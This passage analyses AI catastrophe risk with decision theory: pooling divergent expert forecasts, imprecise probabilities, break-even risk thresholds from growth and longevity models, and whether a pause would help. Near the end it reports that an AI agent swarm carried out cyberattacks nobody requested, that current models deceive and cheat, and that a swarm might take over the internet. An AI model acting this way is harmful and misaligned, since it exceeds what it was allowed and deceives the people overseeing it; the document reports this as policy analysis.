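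The argument is weaker when applied to AI. Suppose the sceptics see a 10% chance of an AI-driven economic boom by 2030 and the concerned group sees a 50% chance, but both consider a boom irrelevant to the risk of catastrophe. Averaging their views gives a 17% chance of catastrophe if there is a boom and 7% if there isn't. This is defensible, because the concerned group thought a boom much more likely, so a boom would be a reason to trust its other forecasts more. Elkin and Wheeler accept that learning of a disagreement can make seemingly irrelevant facts relevant, and they restrict their principle to cases where it doesn't. The principle will therefore often not apply to a government that is trying to work out which group to trust. The Riga example is also not an argument against every way of reaching a single number, because the geometric mean of odds keeps the coin irrelevant.

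A simpler argument for imprecision is that, among real peers, there is no reason to prefer one person's number. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, Stewart and Ojea Quintana question the common assumption that a group's collective opinion must be a single probability if its members have precise credences.

But the groups may not be peers. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects to giving peers equal weight because the distribution of opinions is only part of the evidence. The original evidence matters too, and one person may have judged it correctly while the other did not. Elkin and Wheeler reply that lacking evidence about who made the mistake is different from having no evidence of a mistake. This is a good reply for someone who can't tell which side reasoned better. Officials who study the arguments might be able to tell, and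 could then drop either the 0.12% or the 20% figure.

### Objections to inferring ambiguity from disagreement

Disagreement between people doesn't imply indeterminacy within any one of them. Everyone in a survey could have a precise credence, reason perfectly and still disagree. Suppose one person starts with a credence of 0.12% in a catastrophe and another with 20%, because they have different general views about how often the world changes suddenly. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the first person moves to 1.2% and the second to 71%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 208.

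Lasting disagreement doesn't show that anyone's credence is or should be imprecise. A government could start from a precise credence and treat the forecasts as further evidence. A defender of imprecision can ask what justifies that starting point when the forecasters disagree about where to start. The answer depends on whether the evidence favours some starting points over others, which a survey can't show. Agreement doesn't show that credences are precise, either. If 100 people each considered anything from 0.1% to 20% defensible, they might all write down 5% because it is a round number.

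Some of the extreme answers may also be careless. On one question, an expert in the ransomware study gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability, even though a more capable AI should help attackers more. But carelessness seems unlikely to explain most of the spread. The experts on Murphy and colleagues' panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Murphy and colleagues also found that members of the public who had forecast well in other studies did not systematically expect faster or slower AI progress than those who had forecast badly.

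In the example with 100 forecasters, the range from 0.05% to 16% already leaves out the 20 most extreme answers. To bring the top of the range below 5%, a government would have to dismiss the 24 highest answers.

### Conflicting advice and imprecise advice

Two advisers can agree that a risk is somewhere between 0.12% and 20%, or one can say 0.12% and the other 20%. The lowest and highest probabilities are the same in both cases, so the maxmin rule would lead to the same choice in the running example. But people often react differently to the two cases. In *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, Gajdos and Vergnaud quote the psychologist Michael Smithson's hypothesis that conflicting messages from two equally believable sources disturb people more than vague messages that agree. Smithson found support for it among students, and Laure Cabantous among professional actuaries.

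Later evidence is less clear. In *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked 80 people who worked for US insurers to price cover against a $100,000 loss from a flood, hurricane or fire. Two risk-modelling firms supplied the probabilities. They either agreed on 1%, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. For one-year cover, average premiums were 25% higher when the firms agreed on the range than when they agreed on 1%, and 30% higher when they disagreed. The difference between the range and the disagreement wasn't significant overall, and for fires the insurers charged significantly less when the firms disagreed than when they agreed on the range.

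The rise of 25% to 30% is weak evidence of ambiguity aversion. An insurer who averaged 0.5% and 2% would get 1.25% and charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 instead of the $1,250 that average gives. Their medians are better evidence because they rose by at least 50%.

The insurers also explained the two kinds of advice differently. In the fire scenario, when the firms gave conflicting estimates, 44% of insurers agreed that at least one firm had done its work badly, compared with 15% when both firms said 1%. When the firms gave the same range, insurers were more likely to say that the task was difficult. Blaming a firm makes sense for house fires, because insurers have good records of them. Blaming an expert could be a mistake with AI, because most surveys ask for a single number, so two experts who would both have preferred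 to answer "0.1% to 20%" may give conflicting numbers.

Conflict between experts can also make people less cautious. In an experiment in Paris, engineering students considered a possible loss of €1,000. When two experts both put the risk at 10%, the students thought it as bad as losing €146 for certain. That rose to €221 when both experts said 0% to 20%, but fell to €102 when one said 0% and the other 20%. The students apparently gave extra weight to the expert who was certain there would be no loss. If policymakers do the same, AI experts can gain influence by exaggerating their confidence.

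### Discount rates

Economists have already had to decide whether expert disagreement about the discount rate was noise. The discount rate is the rate at which the value placed on a benefit falls for each year it is delayed, and it has a large effect on climate policy. A pound received in 100 years is worth about 50 times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5%. Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists which rate to use for climate projects, and their answers ranged from −3% to 27%.

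Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that the question could be read in two ways. Some economists may have stated an ethical view about what we owe to future generations. Asking more economists would then describe the disagreement better without reducing it, so the standard deviation is the right measure of spread. Others may have been predicting future interest rates. In that case each extra prediction adds information, so the right measure is the standard error.

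Weitzman's method in effect treated the answers as ethical views. He averaged the present values they implied, and over long periods the lowest discount rates account for nearly all of that average. The resulting rate falls from 4% for the first year to 1.27% over 400 years. Treating the answers as predictions makes the rate fall much less, even if the economists shared so much information that their answers were only as informative as those of 12 independent experts. The social cost of carbon, the estimated harm from emitting one more ton, is three times as high if the answers are treated as ethical views than if they are treated as predictions.

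If the 100 forecasters in the example count as only 12 independent ones, the 95% range widens to between 0.27% and 3.6%, which is still below 5%. The range reaches 5% if they count as only about seven.

Estimates of AI risk look more like predictions than ethical views, since whether a catastrophe happens is a matter of fact. But disagreement about the probability of a catastrophe could last as long as an ethical disagreement, because nobody will ever be able to look up that probability, whereas economists will eventually be able to look up the average interest rate and see whose prediction was closest.

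*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey of 272 experts, also separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. It classes disagreement about who is vulnerable to each risk as mainly factual, and disagreement about who should be responsible as mainly about values. Experts' judgments of severity differed most over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. They disagreed more about dangers with no track record, such as misalignment, than about dangers with one, such as cybercrime. Noise and ambiguity would both produce this pattern, because scarce data allows larger errors and more ways of weighing the evidence.

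### Climate tipping points

Climate scientists have asked experts for ranges directly. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues surveyed experts about five possible tipping points, including the melting of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. For three levels of warming, 43 scientists gave lower and upper bounds on the probability that humanity would trigger each one. Another nine declined to give any probabilities.

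Individual scientists gave imprecise probabilities, and they also disagreed with each other. A third of the intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and some were nearly as wide as the whole scale, which would represent total ignorance. Different scientists' intervals were also far apart. Kriegler and colleagues treated uncertainty about how much weight each expert deserved as a separate source of imprecision, and checked how much the combined interval widened when they varied the weights.

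Even so, Kriegler and colleagues deduced from the surveyed scientists' lower probabilities that the chance of triggering at least one of the five events was no less than 16% if the world warmed by 2–4°C above its 2000 level, and no less than 56% if it warmed by more than 4°C. If a similar survey found that the chance of an AI catastrophe was at least 16%, a government in the running example would refuse to build, however high the upper probabilities were.

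Kriegler and colleagues admit that scientists who worried about tipping points may have been more likely to take part. They also note that being asked about a specific disaster can make it seem more likely. Letting scientists give probability ranges helps with this second problem, because they can express concern with a high upper probability and doubt with a lower probability of zero.

The survey also includes a clear example of experts weighing the same evidence differently. The experts on El Niño tended to split into two groups as the assumed warming increased. Two experts relied on comparisons of many climate models, which showed no consistent trend. Others relied on the models that best reproduced the present climate of the tropical Pacific, some of which showed El Niño conditions becoming more persistent. Both approaches are defensible, and other scientists can examine them.

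### Evidence that would separate the readings

Surveys of AI risk could copy this method by asking each expert for the lowest and highest probabilities they consider reasonable. If the sceptics said 0.01% to 10% and the concerned group said 1% to 40%, the overlap would suggest that both groups found the evidence ambiguous and had picked different numbers from similar ranges. If their ranges were narrow and far apart, each group would consider the other's view unreasonable.

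Researchers could measure noise by asking the same people again a few months later, in somewhat different words. If one person's two answers differed about as much as two people's answers do, most of the spread would be noise. To test for selection, researchers could pay randomly chosen experts to study both sides for several weeks. If most ended up close to one camp, the other camp's estimates would probably reflect who had chosen to join it.

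The Forecasting Research Institute suggests testing whether people who trust multi-step theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts on other subjects. A clear result would bear directly on what divides the two groups, and researchers could get it without waiting to see what AI does. The institute doubts that any single question would narrow the gap much, because people who expected that would already disagree less. It also leaves open how much to trust a group's views about 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030.

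## Whether to build advanced AI at all

The 5% break-even probability in the running example comes from invented payoffs. Economists and philosophers have calculated others from explicit assumptions about what people would gain from advanced AI and lose in a catastrophe. Their results run from about 0.001% to 97%, a much wider range than 0.12% to 20%.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, society chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual US rate, but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up".

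As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop using the AI when

value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction.

The right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10. In the United States today, the trade-offs people make between money and safety imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so the left-hand side is about 6. Americans should therefore run the AI until they are rich enough for the left-hand side to reach 10.

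How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure curvature with a number, γ. If γ is 1, which they call logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. With logarithmic utility, the calculation goes as follows:

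1. The ratio rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. To go from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.
2. At 10% a year, that takes 40 years.
3. The chance of surviving 40 years at a yearly risk of 1% is about 67%, so people should accept a 33% chance of extinction.

If γ is 2, the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has grown by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. At 2% a year, the right-hand side is 5, which is already below 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

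Jones's other model is closer to the running example, because all the risk comes when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking. In the last two columns, AI also halves mortality, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
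|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% because it adds little to the value of a year of life when γ is 2. If a year at today's US average consumption is worth 6, a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, once Jones discounts the future.

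Longer lives make much more difference because a person in Jones's model cares about the total chance of dying, regardless of whether the cause is cancer or AI. If γ is 2, the acceptable risk would rise to 21% even if mortality fell by one-third instead of half.

*A.I. & Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a talk to a business audience, rounds these results to 33% with logarithmic utility, "2% or less" if γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% if AI also halves mortality. The 2% figure is right if γ is 3 but too low if γ is 2, where the result is 4.9%, almost the same as the break-even probability in the running example.

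The acceptable risk also depends on how well off people are. If γ is 2, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 10% for someone who consumes half the US average and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. Most of the world's population is poorer than the average American, so a decision-maker acting for everyone would accept more risk than one acting only for Americans.

### Bostrom's go or no-go model

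Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves consumption out and counts years of life. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

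(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

The chance of survival, 1 − *x*, therefore has to be more than 40/1,400, or 2.9%, so *x* must be below 97%. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the threshold for *x* would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each of those years were also twice as good as a year now, the threshold would be 67%.

The 97% threshold assumes that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. By the same reasoning, a person should be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately, and Bostrom accepts that few people would take that bet. He therefore also considers versions in which extra years gradually lose value. Mildly diminishing returns to longer life, an assumption he borrows from health economics, would lower the threshold only to 93%. With discounting, where people care 3% less about each successive year, his formula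 gives a threshold of 44%.

Someone might also think that life after about 70 adds little, however healthy it is. A 30-year-old who expects to reach 70 would then gain almost nothing from a longer life, and the threshold would depend on how much better AI made the next 40 years. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it comes from the illness and loneliness that now accompany old age. Most of his paper is about when to launch superintelligence, and he uses more elaborate models for that question.

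### Much lower thresholds

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner are far less willing to accept risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over and either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30%. At a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk is 45% with logarithmic utility. It falls to 0.28% if γ is 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% if γ is 2.

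Their figure for a γ of 2 is thousands of times lower than Jones's, mainly because they value life much more highly. When γ is 1.5, their figures imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, or roughly $17 million for an average American, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and leaving everything else unchanged would raise their threshold from 0.28% to about 16%. People value their own safety far less than the $17 million figure implies, so 0.28% looks too strict unless extinction is much worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

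Growiec and Prettner also ask how much people would pay to make a dangerous AI safe. Even with logarithmic utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is consistent with accepting a risk of up to 45% when the alternative is to go without AI, because the payment replaces a risky AI with a safe one. The payment is also less extreme than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven-eighths of it is like starting the boom seven years late. The calculation assumes that the payment buys complete safety, which no real programme could guarantee.

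### The interval from 0.12% to 20%

The next table applies several rules to the interval from 0.12% to 20% at eight of these thresholds. The pooled estimates are again 1.7% (geometric mean of odds) and 10.06% (arithmetic mean). Minimax regret gives the same choices as the arithmetic mean.

| Break-even probability | Assumptions | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean or minimax regret | Maxmin | Maximality |
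|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Lives of 1,400 years | Build | Build | Build | Build |
| 35% | 10% growth, almost logarithmic utility | Build | Build | Build | Build |
| 26.5% | 10% growth, γ = 3, half the mortality | Build | Build | Build | Build |
| 16% | 30% growth, γ = 1.5, life valued as in Jones's model | Build | Build | Never build | Either |
| 4.9% | 10% growth, γ = 2 | Build | Never build | Never build | Either |
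| 1.9% | 10% growth, γ = 3 | Build | Never build | Never build | Either |
| 0.28% | 30% growth, γ = 1.5, life valued much more highly | Never build | Never build | Never build | Either |
| 0.001% | 30% growth, γ = 2, life valued more highly still | Never build | Never build | Never build | Never build |

If the threshold is 97%, even most people who expect a catastrophe should build advanced AI. Of the forecasts mentioned earlier, only Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9% is clearly high enough to rule out building it. If the threshold is 0.001%, even the sceptics should refuse to build. The rules disagree only when the threshold is between 0.12% and 20%.

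Eight of the 12 thresholds in Jones's table are above 20%. The other four all combine a γ of 2 or 3 with no gain in life expectancy. Someone who accepts one of those four combinations needs to decide how to handle the interval. Every rule gives the same answer for someone who expects AI to halve mortality or who has nearly logarithmic utility. Two officials with the same imprecise credence and the same rule could therefore disagree about building AI because one of them thinks the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer.

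The comparison is rough because the forecasts and the models are about slightly different risks. Both groups of forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI, but a government needs to know the chance if someone does. Correcting for this probably makes little difference. Dividing 20% by 88%, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI will outperform people by 2100, gives 23%, which is still below 26.5%. A larger problem is that Jones and Bostrom model an immediate launch, which could be more dangerous than one in 2060.

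Risk aversion could also change the result for thresholds not far above 20%. If people weight the chance of success by its square, as in the earlier illustration of Buchak's theory, the threshold of 35% falls to 19%. The top of the interval is then above the threshold, so the rules disagree. The threshold of 97% falls only to 83%, so all the rules still favour building.

### Existing people and future people

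Bostrom's 97% counts only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom considers only living people's concern for one another, which he thinks roughly cancels out because old people may want to protect their grandchildren while young people want their parents to live longer. Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, whatever the calculation implies.

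Counting future people could greatly lower the threshold. At the earlier figure of 100 million lives for each millionth of a percentage point, which Haggstrom quotes from Bostrom's work, a 1% risk of extinction would be equivalent to losing at least 100 trillion lives. If the extra 1,360 years for each of today's roughly 8 billion people count as 34 more lives, superintelligence would add about 280 billion lives. The threshold would then be at most 0.003%, and even the sceptics' 0.12% would be far above it. This calculation understates the benefits of superintelligence because it assumes there would be none for people born later.

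A related objection is that extinction is worse than the same expected number of deaths without extinction. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain is as bad as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares about humanity's survival will think the chance of killing everyone is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild. Jones also treats the two kinds of risk alike, and says that people who distinguish them might accept less risk than his figures suggest.

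Bostrom replies that he was examining one moral perspective at a time. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned a similar analysis from a perspective that includes future generations, but left it for later work that "might never get done". He also writes in the paper that its results don't imply any particular policy. He has since told critics that concern for existing people might be one part of a broader moral view, and that governments already act more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

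This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of the comparison with surgery. Bostrom presents that comparison as the appropriate one without limiting it to a single moral view. A patient can agree to a risky operation, whereas a company that launches superintelligence takes the risk on everyone's behalf. Haggstrom thinks a launch should need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Someone who agrees with him could object to building superintelligence even at a risk well below the threshold.

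Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the risk people would accept from AI. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and a γ of 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality. But if AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year, so doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's well-being equally would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

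That result depends on the assumption that lifespans would never increase without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans within 200 years anyway, AI would add no years to the lives of people born after that, but extinction would still deprive them of their entire lives. A person who cares equally about all generations would then accept only an extinction risk much lower than 50%.

People can also have imprecise credences about how far AI would extend life. Suppose γ is 2 and a government has no idea whether AI would halve mortality or leave it unchanged. The break-even probability of catastrophe is 29% if AI would halve mortality and 4.9% if it would not change it. A government that considers the two equally likely has a threshold of about 19%, so it would build if it used the arithmetic mean of the two groups' estimates, 10.06%. A government following maxmin would assume a 20% risk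 and no medical benefit, and refuse. If it were confident that AI would halve mortality, it would build under maxmin even though it still assumed a 20% risk.

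## Whether to pause

A pause postpones the benefits of advanced AI, whereas never building it gives them up for good. A catastrophe may still happen once the pause ends, so the value of a pause depends on how it would change the risk. A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe if researchers use the time to make AI safer. If they learn little, it delays the benefits without making AI much safer. It may even raise the chance of catastrophe, for instance by letting less careful developers take the lead.

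### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery gave a threshold of 97%, but only for a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. The launch can also be delayed, as a patient can wait for a better surgeon, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. His basic timing model uses the same life expectancies as the threshold, which imply yearly death rates of about 2.5% before a launch and 0.07% after a successful one. It adds two inputs, the risk that an immediate launch would kill everyone and the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

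Suppose the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 10% of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is also about two percentage points. Because the gain barely exceeds the loss, the best delay is about eight months.

In general, let *p*₀ be the initial risk, *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *r* the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). Expected remaining life is longest with a delay of

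(1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

or with no delay if this is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

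The best delay is longest when the risk falls at a moderate rate. If it falls quickly, the work is soon done, and if it falls very slowly, waiting achieves too little to justify a long delay. With an initial risk of 80%, the best delay is 18 years if the risk falls by 5% a year. In the running example, the sceptics' risk estimate of 0.12% would justify no delay at any of these rates, and the concerned group's estimate of 20% would justify at most a few years.

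Discounting usually lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. If the risk falls by 10% a year, discounting at 3% raises the best delay from eight months to 2.6 years for an initial risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for an initial risk of 50%. The effect reverses if superintelligence would make life much better, since impatient people want the better life sooner. If each year after the launch were ten times as good as a year now, discounting at 3% would cut the best delay for an initial risk of 50% from about nine years to four.

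The best delay also differs from person to person. With the same 50% risk falling by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should launch sooner, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

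These results are less firm than they look, because waiting too long reduces living people's life expectancy fairly little. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, a delay of 11 years lowers their life expectancy by only about a tenth compared with the eight-month delay that maximizes it. The longer delay also cuts the risk of extinction at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. Anyone willing to give up a tenth of their own expected years for future generations would therefore choose a much longer pause than Bostrom's figures suggest.

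Bostrom also considers when to pause. Before anyone can build superintelligence, safety researchers must study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once a system is ready, they can examine it directly and use it to speed up their own work. He expects safety progress at that stage to be very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that. In many versions of this model, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

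The plan depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet observed. It also puts off the decision to pause until a company's system is most valuable and its rivals may be close behind.

### How a pause could backfire

In Bostrom's timing model, waiting never raises the risk. But he lists 14 ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

Several possible effects of a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Like DiGiovanni, Bostrom worries that reckless developers would gain ground and that hardware and algorithms would build up during the pause. He adds that work could move to less cooperative countries or secret military programmes, and that society would get no practice with intermediate systems before a sudden leap. A pause that comes too early could also seem pointless, which would make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.

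Other harms would count against a pause even if the risk from AI stayed the same. A pause could cause a recession, or lead governments to build a surveillance apparatus to enforce it. It could prolong dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced. It could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who decides each minute to go in a minute later.

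The list covers possible problems but not their likelihood, and some of them depend heavily on how the pause is designed. For instance, a government can leave out an exemption for military projects.

### The running example with a pause

Suppose that never building is unavailable, because someone will build advanced AI sooner or later. The government can allow it now or pause first. A pause costs 1 and multiplies the chance of catastrophe by *k*. At the favourable end *k* is 0.5, so the pause halves the risk, and at the unfavourable end *k* is 1.2, so it raises the risk by a fifth. The expected values are then

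building now: 10 − 200*p*, and pausing: 9 − 200*kp*.

Pausing is better when 200*p*(1 − *k*) is greater than 1, which means *p* is above 0.5% divided by (1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.85, the middle of its range, the break-even probability is about 3.3%. It is 1% if *k* is 0.5 and 20% if *k* is 0.975. If *k* is 1 or more, pausing is never better.

In Bostrom's timing model, safety work that removes 10% of the risk each year would take about 18 months to lower *k* to 0.85.

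| Rule | Building now | Pausing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, arithmetic mean (*p* = 10.06%, *k* = 0.85) | −10.1 | −8.1 | Pause |
| Expected value, geometric mean of odds (*p* = 1.7%, *k* = 0.85) | 6.6 | 6.1 | Build |
| Maxmin (lowest expected value) | −30 | −39 | Build |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 19 | 9 | Pause |
| Maximality | 9.76 to −30 | 8.88 to −39 | Either |

The two pooled estimates lead to different conclusions about pausing because a pause removes a fixed share of the expected loss from catastrophe, and that loss grows with *p*. At 10.06%, the expected loss is about 20, and removing 15% of it is worth 3. At 1.7%, the expected loss is only 3.4, and removing 15% of it is worth 0.5, which is less than the value lost by pausing. At the sceptics' 0.12%, the expected loss is 0.24, so even a pause that made AI perfectly safe would lose more value than it saved.

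Under maxmin, the government compares the worst case for each option. The worst case for building is *p* = 20%. The worst case for pausing is *p* = 20% with *k* = 1.2, which raises the risk to 24% and adds the loss from the pause itself. Maxmin therefore forbids the pause, even though it would forbid building if the government could refuse altogether. The Hurwicz rule, which also gives weight to the best case, favours building whatever the weights, because the best case for pausing, 8.88, is also below the best case for building, 9.76.

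Minimax regret leads to the opposite choice because it compares the options under the same *p* and *k*. When *p* is 20%, building now is worth 19 less than pausing if the pause would have halved *p*, and pausing is worth 9 less than building if the pause would have backfired. A government that wants to keep its largest possible mistake small should therefore pause.

Maximality permits both options because neither is better under every combination of *p* and *k* in the set. Pausing is better by 19 in one of the same two cases and worse by 9 in the other.

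### Ambiguity about the pause itself

If the government knew that *k* was exactly 0.85, the lowest expected value of pausing would be −25 and maxmin would favour the pause. Building would then be the more ambiguous option, because its expected value varies more with *p*. When *k* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2, pausing is the more ambiguous option and maxmin favours building.

The smooth model gives the same reversal, so it doesn't come only from maxmin's focus on the worst case. Take the government that thinks there is an 80% chance that the sceptics are right about *p* and a 20% chance that the concerned group is, with φ(*x*) = −exp(−0.1*x*) as before. Building now is as good as getting −14.6 for certain. If *k* is known to be 0.85, pausing is as good as getting −10.2 for certain, so the government pauses. If *k* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.2, its average is still 0.85, but pausing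 is only as good as getting −17.2 for certain, so the government builds. A government that maximised expected value would pause in both cases, because pausing has the higher expected value by about 0.2.

Aversion to ambiguity favours a pause only if the effects of pausing are less ambiguous than those of continuing. This weakens the common precautionary argument that we should stop because we don't understand what we are building, since we may understand the effects of pausing no better.

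A supporter of a pause can reply that the worst case in the example is artificial, since it combines the concerned group's *p* with a sceptic's view of pauses. Perhaps people who think the risk is 20% also think a pause would cut it by at least a tenth, and only those who put the risk at 0.12% expect a pause to backfire. The lowest expected value of pausing would then be −27, and maxmin would favour the pause. Separate intervals for *p* and *k* leave out any connection between them, as separate intervals for the black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn do.

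This is a good reply to the arithmetic, but some people who take the danger seriously also fear that pauses would backfire. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants development to slow down because the risks are serious, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. A government can't rule out that AI is dangerous and that a pause would backfire merely because both continuing and pausing would then look bad.

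Another reply is that continuing makes the future harder to predict, whereas a pause gives researchers time to understand the systems they already have. In the running example, the risk after a pause would then have its own range, instead of being a multiple of an equally uncertain *p*. A pause would be better under maxmin if the highest reasonable estimate of the risk afterwards were below 19.5%. The supporter would have to show that the top of the range would fall, which is harder than showing that the risk would probably fall.

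### When the risk is very high

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have called for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. They think misaligned superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. Someone with that view has much less reason to fear that a pause will backfire, because a risk already close to 100% can hardly rise.

In the table, a pause is assumed either to halve the risk or to raise it by a fifth, with the risk capped at 100%. The last column shows how likely halving the risk has to be for pausing to have the higher expected value.

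| Chance of catastrophe if building now | Gain if the pause halves it | Loss if the pause backfires | Chance of halving needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 71% |
| 10.06% | 9.1 | 5.0 | 36% |
| 20% | 19 | 9 | 32% |
| 95% | 94 | 11 | 10% |

Someone who puts *p* at 95% should pause even if the pause would probably backfire. DiGiovanni used a range of 45% to 65% to illustrate unclear evidence about whether a pause would help. With that range, a government should pause if *p* is 10.06% or higher and build if *p* is 1.7%. The range leaves the choice open only if *p* is between about 2% and 4.4%.

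Maxmin still ranks building above pausing when *p* is 95%, because the worst case for pausing, a 100% risk plus the cost of the pause, is worse than a 95% risk. This ranking is hard to accept when pausing could gain 94 and lose only 11. Minimax regret and expected value seem better guides here.

Some arguments for a pause don't depend on *k*, such as Haggstrom's demand for majority consent, which would take time to seek. A government that values consent for its own sake should set the cost of the pause below 1. If the cost fell to zero, any *k* below 1 would justify pausing, though a *k* above 1 would still count against it.

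### Proposals in 2026

Public proposals now range from a two-week delay to a permanent ban. In June 2026, according to The US News' *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high*, Anthropic called for a way for leading developers to slow down or pause together if the risks grew too large.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of AI without halting it. His two main reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

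His plan has three steps. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one. Studying that year's models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. In the terms of the example, he thinks *k* has fallen since 2023. This fits Bostrom's view that late pauses achieve more than early ones, but Bostrom would often hurry until superintelligence is ready, while Amodei would slow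 down before then.

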